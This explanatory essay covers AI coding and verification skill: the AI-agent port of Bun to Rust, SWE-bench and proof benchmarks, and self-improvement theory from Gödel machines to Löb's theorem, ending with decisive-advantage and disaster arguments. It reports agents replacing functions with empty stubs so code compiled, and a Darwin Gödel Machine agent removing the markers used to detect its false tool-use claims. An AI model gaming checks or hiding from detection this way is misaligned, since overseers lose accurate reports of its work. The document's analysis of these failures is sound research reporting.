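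People had therefore missed many faults that AI systems can find. This alone doesn't show that AI systems are better at finding faults. Code can stay faulty for years because nobody has read it closely, and changes often introduce new faults. The OpenAI figures don't separate old faults from recent ones.

Counting only new discoveries also leaves out the faults that people find and AI systems miss. The 21-bug test gives some idea of these, because someone had already found all of its bugs. Working from the code alone, Mythos 5 missed ten of them with its best method, and Mythos 5.2 missed six.

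### What false alarms do to the totals

In Anthropic's largest search, Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. How many are real is uncertain because people haven't checked most of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 by late May 2026 and judged 1,726 of those, or 90.8%, to be real.

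If the same rate held for the rest, the total would be about 20,900. But the 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and the best candidates may have been reviewed first. The review shows only that the number of real vulnerabilities is between 1,726 and 22,845. Even at one hour each, checking the remaining candidates would take one person more than ten working years.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made the same objection to the early results, which did not include a false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output. It adds that, in tests, similar models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible faults in code that had already been repaired. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, likewise found that several models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none.

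A tool's false alarms matter more when software has fewer faults. Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty functions and 5% of correct ones, and a program has 10,000 functions. If 500 are faulty, the tool raises 400 correct alarms and 475 false ones, so nearly half its alarms point to real faults. If only 20 are faulty, it raises 16 correct alarms and 499 false ones, so only about 3% do. The tool's error rates are the same in both cases, but most engineers would soon stop reading its reports in the second.

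Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but the project accepted only one, of low severity, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, a Swedish report. This may be partly because other AI tools had already helped to remove two or three hundred bugs from curl, leaving little to find. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing, but he also said that AI tools are much better at finding faults in source code than traditional analysers ever were.

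Real faults can also be less serious than the model rates them. Mythos rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Elektroniktidningen gives a forecast that about 3,900 would still be rated that serious after expert review. Of eight published vulnerabilities that Mythos rated critical, only one kept the rating. In one case, the maintainers rated the fault low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model had the source code, but severity depends on how people install and use the software, which the code often doesn't show.

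Triggering a fault removes many false alarms, as it does for fuzzers. This works less well for logic bugs, because people can recognise an odd result as a fault only if they know the correct one.

### AI against one expert

None of these studies compared the AI system with a human expert who had the same code, tools and time. In the closest comparison, in late 2025, Justin Lin and his colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, although AI agents raised more false alarms than the people did. The task involved probing running computers more than analysing source code, so the result is weak evidence of who would find more logic bugs in a software library.

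The 11 out of 21 bugs that Mythos 5 found blind can't be compared directly with the results of a 1987 experiment by Basili and Selby, in which programmers also found about half of the faults. Those programmers read programs of a few hundred lines, while SQLite has more than 100,000. They also knew that each program contained faults and had a specification to compare it with, information that Mythos 5 lacked in the blind trials.

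## Can AI systems change large software without breaking it?

Repairing a fault in one part of a large program can break another part that worked. Adding features and tidying up old code carry the same risk. People find large systems hard to change mainly because distant parts depend on one another, so an AI system with more patience and a larger memory than a person should have a clear advantage.

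### Changes that should and shouldn't alter behaviour

Some changes should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as refactoring, which reorganises code to make it easier to work with, or porting, which rewrites it in another language. The old program then shows what the new one should do for every input. New features and bug fixes change some of the behaviour on purpose, so the old program shows only what must stay the same, and someone has to decide what the new behaviour should be.

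Developers usually check both kinds of change with regression testing, which means rerunning tests that the old version passed. This takes little effort, but it covers only behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs, gives an example in *Bun v1.4.3* (2026). Bun's developers ported a type checker, a tool that finds places where a program uses the wrong kind of data. The port passed all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests, but the developers didn't consider this enough for such a complex program. They deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects to produce many error messages, then checked that the original and the port reported every error with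 the same file, line, column and error code. For one project, both reported the same 596 errors across 16 configurations.

An equivalence proof shows that two versions of a program give the same result for every input that meets the proof's assumptions. For example, Bloch recommended two repairs for the line that computes the midpoint in binary search. One subtracts before halving, and the other adds and then shifts the bits. To check that they are equivalent, a programmer can use a solver to search for values of low and high that make them differ. There are none as long as 0 ≤ low ≤ high. But if low is −2 and high is −1, the first repair returns −2 and the second returns 2,147,483,646. For programs with loops, the proof also needs an invariant that links the variables of the two versions, and finding one for a large program can be as hard as verifying the program from scratch.

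### The port of Bun

In May 2026, Sumner used AI agents to port Bun from Zig to Rust. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* counts the port among the largest public conversions of code by AI. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and many of Bun's faults came from forgetting to release memory, releasing it twice, or using it after release. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the new version passed all of Bun's tests on every supported platform after 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents mostly ran on a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

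The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, because Rust's compiler needs to know this.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. They fixed about 16,000 errors that the compiler reported.
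4. They got simple commands to run, then worked through the failing tests.

For most of this work, one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, 64 agents worked at once. In one case, new code called a library to close a channel between programs, then released the channel's memory before the library had finished using it. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake.

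Sumner mostly corrected the process rather than the code. He decided to translate everything at once and to keep the design as close as possible to the original. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the project disrupted each other's work with commands that set aside or discard changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when the agents had to make everything compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. The empty functions compiled, so a person had to notice the problem. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He also compared much of the old and new code himself. This "one engineer" had written the original version and knew it better than anyone.

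Bun's test suite served as the oracle, which is engineers' term for whatever decides whether a result is right. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it runs unchanged on both versions. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any tests. Techzine reports that critics complained some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass, and Sumner's statement doesn't rule this out.

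The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate, but even if it is several times too high, the agents were still much faster.

### Faults in the new version

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, or things the port had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so code inside its brackets always runs, but the version of a Rust program that users receive leaves out `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets. One of these checks contained an instruction that added a file to a list. It worked in the developers' debug version, but the released version never added the file, so automatic reloading of web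 pages sometimes failed.

In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. People make both kinds of mistake too, because a familiar-looking line or a plausible constant is easy to overlook.

Nineteen regressions would be one for every 28,000 lines of the original, but this counts only what people had noticed within eight weeks, before the first stable release on 20 August. Later problems are hard to attribute to the port. Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues of all kinds, according to Bun. The next release fixed two regressions, one of which Bun traces to version 1.4.1 rather than the port. The stable release also contained many new features and deliberate changes. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese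 migration log, describes four things that broke on upgrading, but refers readers to Bun's list of intended changes.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises the best objection. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the old version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to check a million new lines. Part of the answer is that many of the old bugs were memory errors, and Rust's compiler now rules out most of these without any test. It can't do so inside blocks marked "unsafe", which held about 4% of the new code and where the programmer is responsible for preventing such errors. The compiler also doesn't catch a missing list entry or a wrong constant. Kelley's objection holds for faults like these, as the 19 regressions confirm, since they all got past the tests.

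Kelley also argues that more effort on the Zig version would have removed its bugs, and that the reduction in Bun's file size had nothing to do with Rust. He has an interest too, because he created Zig, the language Bun abandoned. Nobody can settle the point, because no team spent the same effort on the Zig version.

Releasing the port also took much longer than passing the tests. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Bun (2026) dates the stable release to 20 August, 98 days later. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists release dates the developers announced and missed during that time. The new features may account for some of the delay.

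The new version works for real users. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the program. In one of Sumner's tests, after 2,000 successive builds of the same project, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the new version behaved better than the previous stable release under its own conditions. It added that people still needed to audit the unsafe code and review the translation.

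This single success shows that agents directed by one expert can port half a million lines in under two weeks and produce a program that many people use. It doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because a company would have little reason to publicise a failed port. Bun was also an unusually favourable case, because it had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, a complete working original to copy, and an engineer who knew every part of it, while many old business systems have none of these.

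### Repairs that pass the tests

An AI repairing a program cannot preserve all of the program's behaviour, because some of it is wrong. The standard test of AI repairs is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users reported in Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code, and its patch must pass hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 resolves 85.0% of the problems, according to *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026).

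Such a score is hard to interpret because the tests reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them, about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Ma and colleagues found that around a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. At that rate, the true share of correct repairs would be about 64% rather than 85%.

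The repairs are also small. The average fix in SWE-bench Verified touches two functions and 14 lines. Tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection, are larger, averaging nine functions and 146 lines. But SWE-bench Pro also relies on hidden tests, which faulty patches can pass. Neither collection measures whether a patch makes the next change harder, because the agent never has to make that next change.

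Passing automated tests is a poor substitute for review by a project's maintainers. In a study that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some human patches that the projects had accepted. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other code. The study doesn't set a limit on what current agents could get accepted, because its agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to the maintainers' comments.

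### Repairs with proofs

SWE-Proof replaces the hidden tests with formal specifications for the same 500 problems. In one, the charting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the chart's frame from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each of the frame's four sides to touch a point. Without the second condition, an enormous frame would satisfy the specification.

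A repair usually calls many functions that it doesn't change, and verifying them all would take too long. Ma and colleagues therefore described each of these functions with an axiom, a short statement of what it does. They tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. They also checked that the correct repair satisfies each specification, that the original faulty code doesn't, and that small deliberate mistakes in the repair make the proof fail.

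The guarantee is still limited, because the proof covers a version of the repair written for the verifier, while the project runs ordinary Python. No proof shows that the two versions behave the same way, so Ma and colleagues compared them on at least 100,000 generated inputs per problem. In some cases the comparison used a translation that an agent had written, which they call the weakest link.

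Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of the problems when it was given a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification and verify its repair against that, it did no better than without one. Its faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour, as the Matplotlib specification would have done without its second condition. In Anthropic's tests on old bugs, the model similarly found nearly twice as many when it knew the rule that the code broke.

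The improvement to 95.1% may partly reflect how Ma and colleagues built the specifications. The agents that wrote them saw the correct repair and the hidden tests, and adjusted each specification so that code satisfying it would also pass the tests. Ma and colleagues checked that the specifications didn't give away the repair. But if some tests require details that the problem report never mentions, as OpenAI's audit suggests, the specifications would have supplied those details.

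Their figures for the model's own specifications appear inconsistent. They report that 56% passed an audit, so 44% failed, but they also report failure rates of 92% for problems the model didn't resolve and 51% for those it did. An overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts, so the figures may come from different sets of specifications. On any of these figures, around half of the specifications were faulty, and faults were much more common where the repair also failed.

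### Code and proofs for a whole project

In the tests on seL4 and Iris described earlier, experts had already written the program, the specifications and the supporting lemmas. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) supplied only the specifications. They translated 43 real projects into Lean and removed the code of 743 functions. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove that they met all the specifications (2,705 across the 43 projects). In a second version, agents received working code and had to write only the proofs. The table shows how many projects each agent completed.

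| Agent | Code and proofs | Proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent met 87.3% of the individual specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. If its failures had been scattered at random, it would have completed a project with the average number of specifications, 63, only about once in 5,000 attempts, so the failures must have been concentrated in a few projects. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects weren't close to completion, with more than ten specifications left to prove.

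Ye and colleagues trace these clusters to missing invariants that many specifications share. In one of their projects, a simple bank, a typical easy specification says that a new account has a balance of zero, and an agent can prove it by looking at one function. Suppose another specification says that transfers never change the total amount of money. Its proof might need to know that no account appears in the ledger twice. The agent then has to think of that condition and prove that every operation in the bank preserves it. If it doesn't, every specification that depends on the condition stays unproved, and retrying each one separately won't help.

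Agents that completed a project had mostly built a collection of reusable lemmas. When they also wrote the code, a median of 73.6% of the lines in their proofs belonged to these lemmas. Across the other runs in which agents also wrote the code, the success rate was 83.9% for specifications that needed no lemma in the best agent's proof and 50.6% for those that needed a chain of four or more. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of the success in the tests on existing proofs came from the experts' lemmas.

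Some agents made the proofs easier by choosing simpler code. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a slower one that met the same specifications, and proved all 250 of them. With the original algorithms it proved only 201. The new code was correct, but the engineers who chose the complicated algorithm presumably wanted its speed, which no specification covered. On harder projects, agents changed functions in ways that broke proofs or prevented other files from compiling. Agents usually settled on their code early and kept working on the proofs, even when different code would have been easier to verify.

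Vero probably understates what these models can do with more time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when the 90 minutes ran out, and about 78% of their unproved specifications had no attempted proof. But the tasks are smaller than the word "project" suggests. The best agent's code had a median length of 65 lines. Vero also excludes programs that do several things at once, and neither version of the test involves changing a program that already works.

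### Keeping software and proofs in working order

A change to a verified program also changes the theorem about it, so someone has to repair the proof. A change to under 5% of the code can take a person-year to verify again, as the late addition to seL4 showed. A proof can also break when the program stays the same. A new version of an SMT solver may fail to solve a problem that the old version could solve. In Lean or Rocq, an automatic tactic may apply a different lemma after a library update, so that the next proof step no longer works.

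Such breakages are a nuisance, but a proof checker rejects the broken proof and shows where it fails, whereas a missing regression test gives no warning. Agents should therefore be as well suited to repairing proofs as to finding them, and they can start from the old proof. Ye and colleagues list tests of this kind of maintenance as future work, so this conclusion rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

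Researchers have measured the effects of AI on ordinary code, though mostly with older tools. Hao He and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings from analysis tools rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and these increases lasted. Markus Borg and his colleagues found no such harm in a controlled experiment with 151 people, most of them professional programmers. Some participants added a feature with AI help and others without it. A second group then extended the code without AI, and did about equally well with both kinds.

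The two results are compatible. A programmer who adds one feature can read everything the AI writes, but over months of heavy use people may stop reading closely and let small problems accumulate. Neither study covers agents that work largely on their own, as they now do on Bun. According to Piirainen, an automated account made 15,800 changes to Bun in a single month, compared with 790 by Sumner, and more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. Nobody can read over 500 changes a day, so Bun's developers depend on tests and reviewing agents to catch the writing agents' mistakes.

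## Could an AI use these skills to redesign itself?

Claude Code includes Bun, so the agents that ported Bun to Rust rewrote some of the software that Claude depends on. Early writers on AI and programming were mainly interested in a much more thorough version of this. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote about "seed AIs" in *Coding A Transhuman AI*, and the announcement *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defines a seed AI as one that "can understand and rewrite its own source code".

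### Stages of understanding

Yudkowsky did not expect a seed AI to improve quickly at first. In the 2002 paper, he writes that a young AI would have to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers, who would make nearly all the progress. The table compares the four stages of his scale of code understanding with the evidence on current systems.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Evidence |
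|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite code without changing the algorithm | Ordinary compilers do this. |
| 2 | Change algorithms to suit the purpose of the code | Agents replaced complicated algorithms with simpler ones that met the same specifications. |
| 3 | Invent and test algorithms, guided by measures of how well its own thinking works | Agents invent changes to their own tools and test them, as described below. |
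| 4 | Trace a connection from intelligence in general, through its own thinking, to its code and stored data, and add a new kind of thinking | Very little. Human researchers can't trace this connection for a language model either. |

The scale measures understanding rather than success. Yudkowsky points out that an AI able to invent algorithms may still invent worse ones than its programmers would. An AI could also improve itself by trial and error without reaching the last stage.

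### The Gödel machine

Trial and error is risky for a system that rewrites itself many times, because even a small chance of lasting damage from each rewrite adds up. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that avoids this risk by changing its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its utility, which is the quantity it tries to maximise. Utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, taking the cost of computing into account. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

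utility of switching now > utility of keeping the present code

When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

The right-hand side includes everything that the present code might discover later. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 100 units of reward, but if it searched a little longer it would find one worth 120, even after subtracting the reward lost to the delay. Switching now is then the worse choice, so the machine can't prove that it is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best available, given its axioms and its initial way of searching. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

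The guarantee is less useful than it sounds. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives exponentially less time to longer ones. If there are ten possible instructions, a 30-instruction program gets about one step in 10³⁰. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would take more than 30,000 years to reach that program's first step. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal only in a technical sense that ignores constant factors, however large.

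AI systems like those that proved the Iris lemmas would search for proofs far better. The axioms are a harder problem, because most useful changes affect people and things that nobody can describe exactly. For example, to prove that a rewrite would make it a better assistant, an AI would need axioms about the people it assists.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, but says that people couldn't make much use of them either. This is unconvincing, because programmers constantly improve software by changing it and testing the result. A machine that accepted only proven improvements would miss most of these gains.

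### Löb's theorem

A self-improving AI also has to decide whether to trust its successor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable agent that follows the same rule. The first agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would have little need for the successor. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If both agents use the same logic, the first agent has to show that its own logic is reliable about safety.

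In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that prevents this. Let T be a system of logic that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. With □ standing for "T can prove", logicians write this as

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation that uses a self-referential sentence, ψ, which means "if T can prove this sentence, then φ". Assume that T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ". The argument then goes roughly as follows:

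1. If T can prove ψ, it can prove what ψ means: "if T can prove ψ, then φ". It can also prove that it can prove ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. From these two results, T can prove φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if T can prove ψ, then T can prove φ".
3. Combined with the assumption, this gives "if T can prove ψ, then φ".
4. That statement is ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
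5. T can also prove that it has done so, and with step 3 this proves φ.

If T could prove that its proofs of "0 = 1" are trustworthy, it could prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) states the general result that a proof system can prove its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement.

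Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences for self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that each agent in their model can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. The first agent's logic could include a hundred extra axioms, added one at a time, each asserting that the logic before it was added is consistent. But each generation would have to drop at least one of these axioms, so none would be left after a hundred generations.

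### Ways round the theorem

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to keep a fixed proof checker. The theorem prevents an agent from approving all of its successor's future proofs unseen, but the agent can still check each proof when it arrives. The successor could then be arbitrarily intelligent, provided that it submitted a proof before every important action. Rocq's checker checked Claude's proofs in this way. The disadvantages are that the successor is never allowed to change the checker and that every important action needs a formal proof.

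Nik Weaver suggests a related restriction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The second agent is not allowed to act and only proves theorems for the first. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Weaver also replaces "provable" with a weaker notion, assertibility, which lets a system endorse its own reasoning in a limited sense.

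Another option is to change the logic. Ahrenbach lists what the derivation needs: self-referential sentences, two standard rules for combining and extending beliefs, and the principle that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. He thinks any human-like reasoner must be able to handle self-reference, so one of the other principles must be dropped. He presents two logics that avoid the theorem. An agent that dropped the last principle could believe something without believing that it did.

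Simply letting an agent trust its successors can also go wrong. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that must make sure someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will make sure of this, so it doesn't need to press the button now. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Probability may offer a better solution. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this to outline proofs that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Their results assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks.

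In the simplest proof, the agent chooses its behaviour for every possible situation in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Demski and colleagues find this unrealistic. An agent that decides one situation at a time can fail to co-ordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it can't remember what it pressed on the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. The second proof assumes that such failures don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

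Christiano, Neyman and Xu think a system might be able to trust itself if it makes estimates that later arguments can overturn, but they don't prove it. None of these proposals yet gives an AI a practical way to establish that a more capable successor is safe. But Löb's theorem doesn't prevent developers or AI systems from building such a successor, because they can go ahead without proving it safe.

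### A short program and billions of numbers

The larger problem for the seed AI argument is that very little of a language model's ability is in its source code. In 2023, the programmer Andrej Karpathy released a program of about 700 lines of C that runs Meta's Llama 2. Commercial systems need much more code to run quickly on many processors, but the code still mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The smallest version of Llama 2 has about 7 billion parameters, also called weights, which determine what it writes.

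An AI that understood those 700 lines perfectly could prove that they do the arithmetic correctly, and perhaps make them faster, but it would learn almost nothing about why the model gives a particular answer. No programmer chose the individual weights, and no comments, modules or variable names explain them. The AI also couldn't prove that the model is a good one, because there is no specification of what a good language model does.

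Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, usually robustness. For example, they might prove that a network that recognises a cat in a photograph will still do so if each pixel's brightness changes by at most 1%. This is an exact statement about an enormous number of possible pictures, but they are all slight variations of one photograph, and somebody still had to decide that the photograph shows a cat.

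In 2017, Guy Katz and his colleagues verified properties of 45 neural networks developed for an experimental system that prevents drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons of a kind that is either on or off. The neurons can form far too many on-off patterns to check one by one, so they extended an SMT solver to rule out large groups of patterns at once. Some of the proofs still took many hours, and the researchers showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete.

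Later tools calculate a range for each neuron's output, much as abstract interpretation does for a program's variables, and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide. By the mid-2020s they could prove robustness for some image networks with millions of weights. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and text has no obvious equivalent to a small change in brightness, since replacing one word can change the correct answer.

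In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and their colleagues came closer to proving what a language model can do. They trained tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved minimum accuracy rates for them. Their shortest proofs relied on understanding how the network worked. Without it, a proof either had to cover far more cases or gave a weaker guarantee. So an AI that was much better at proof would probably also need to be much better at explaining weights, which is a different skill from analysing code.

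### Tests instead of proofs

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and their colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It is a programming agent that edits its own Python code, and it works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent.
2. It picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent studies its own failures on programming tasks, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code.
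4. The new agent attempts the tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a sample of SWE-bench problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model, so the gains did not depend entirely on the original model.

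These gains are large, but the agents rewrote only the program around the language model, not the model itself. That program is ordinary code of a kind that people also write. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

One experiment also showed the danger of relying on tests. The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function could make a similar change and prove it was an improvement.

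Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, changed the selection rule later in 2025. They had noticed that the agents with the best scores did not always have the best descendants. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore estimates an agent's promise from the results of all its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench problems, it solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, and used less than half the computing time. The scores differ by only two problems, so the time saved is better evidence of progress.

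Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score best on an automatic test. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. An AI system had thus helped to produce its own successor, but it did so by speeding up code with an exact specification and an obvious measure of success, which did not require understanding Gemini's weights.

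### Whether improvements lead to more improvements

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes, where the effect of pushing one depends on how many others it knocks over. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *r* more of the same size. If *r* is less than 1, one improvement eventually leads to a total of 1/(1−*r*) improvements, including itself. This total is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something lowers *r* below 1. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew at what point *r* would reach 1, and he warned against assuming exponential growth in the early stages.

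The examples above don't establish a value for *r*. AlphaEvolve made training more efficient, but more efficient training doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding further efficiencies. The Darwin Gödel Machine used improved agents to make further improvements, but always with the same language model and the same kind of task.

Parts of AI research that don't speed up will also limit the gain. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on *n* processors when only a fraction *f* of its work can be shared among them:

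speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Brooks's arithmetic for programming also applies to research. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, but the other 20% consisted of waiting for training runs, research would go about 3.6 times as fast. It could not go more than five times as fast, however quickly AI did its share, unless training runs took less time or researchers needed fewer of them.

METR's time horizons and OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, both described earlier, don't establish a value for *r* either, because neither measures how much each generation of models contributes to the next.

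Sotala's condition is that minds must be easy to understand and modify, but language models have turned out to be easier to modify than to understand. Developers can copy a model exactly and change all of its weights by training it further, but they understand only fragments of how it works. Sotala considered this possibility, citing Richard Loosemore's argument that the behaviour of a whole mind might not be derivable from the behaviour of its parts. In that case, Sotala expected self-improvement to be slower but still possible, through systematic exploration of similar designs. He suggested that a digital mind could make thousands or even millions of modified copies of itself, test them over a long period and delete the ones that turned out worse.

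Skill at formally analysing software would help with only part of such a search. An AI could use it to make the training code faster and to show that the tests run as intended, but the AI would still have to train and test each new model to find out whether it was better.

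## Would the advantage be decisive?

An AI could use its skill with software to redesign itself, but it could have a large lead over people even if it never changed its own code. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on the goal.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

People use "decisive" to mean three different things. An AI may do a task better than any person. It may do the task better than people who have the best tools, even if those people add staff or take more time. Or it may have a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, but it gives its owner no lead over other people with calculators.

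In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most demanding of these ideas a decisive strategic advantage, defined as an advantage "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). Sotala adds a lesser category, a major strategic advantage, which would let an AI cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.

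### What the larger arguments need

In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher examines how such advantages support larger arguments about AI. His "Decisive Advantage Thesis" is the claim that future AI could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans, and he finds that two arguments use it.

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Danaher points out that this requires AI to beat people at everything needed to create intelligent machines. Skill at analysing code is only part of that, since most of a language model's ability is in its weights rather than its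 code.

Danaher also says that if the advantage were not decisive, the explosion would already have happened. This doesn't follow, because a small advantage over people, if it was in the right abilities, could be enough to cross the threshold for an explosion. In Yudkowsky's domino comparison, raising *r* from just 0.95 to 1.05 turns a chain that dies out into one that continues.

The other argument predicts disaster:

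1. If something is vastly more powerful than people and has goals that conflict with theirs, disaster for people is likely to follow.
2. Any AI more intelligent than people is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are.
3. Its goals are likely to conflict with theirs.
4. Such an AI is therefore likely to bring disaster.

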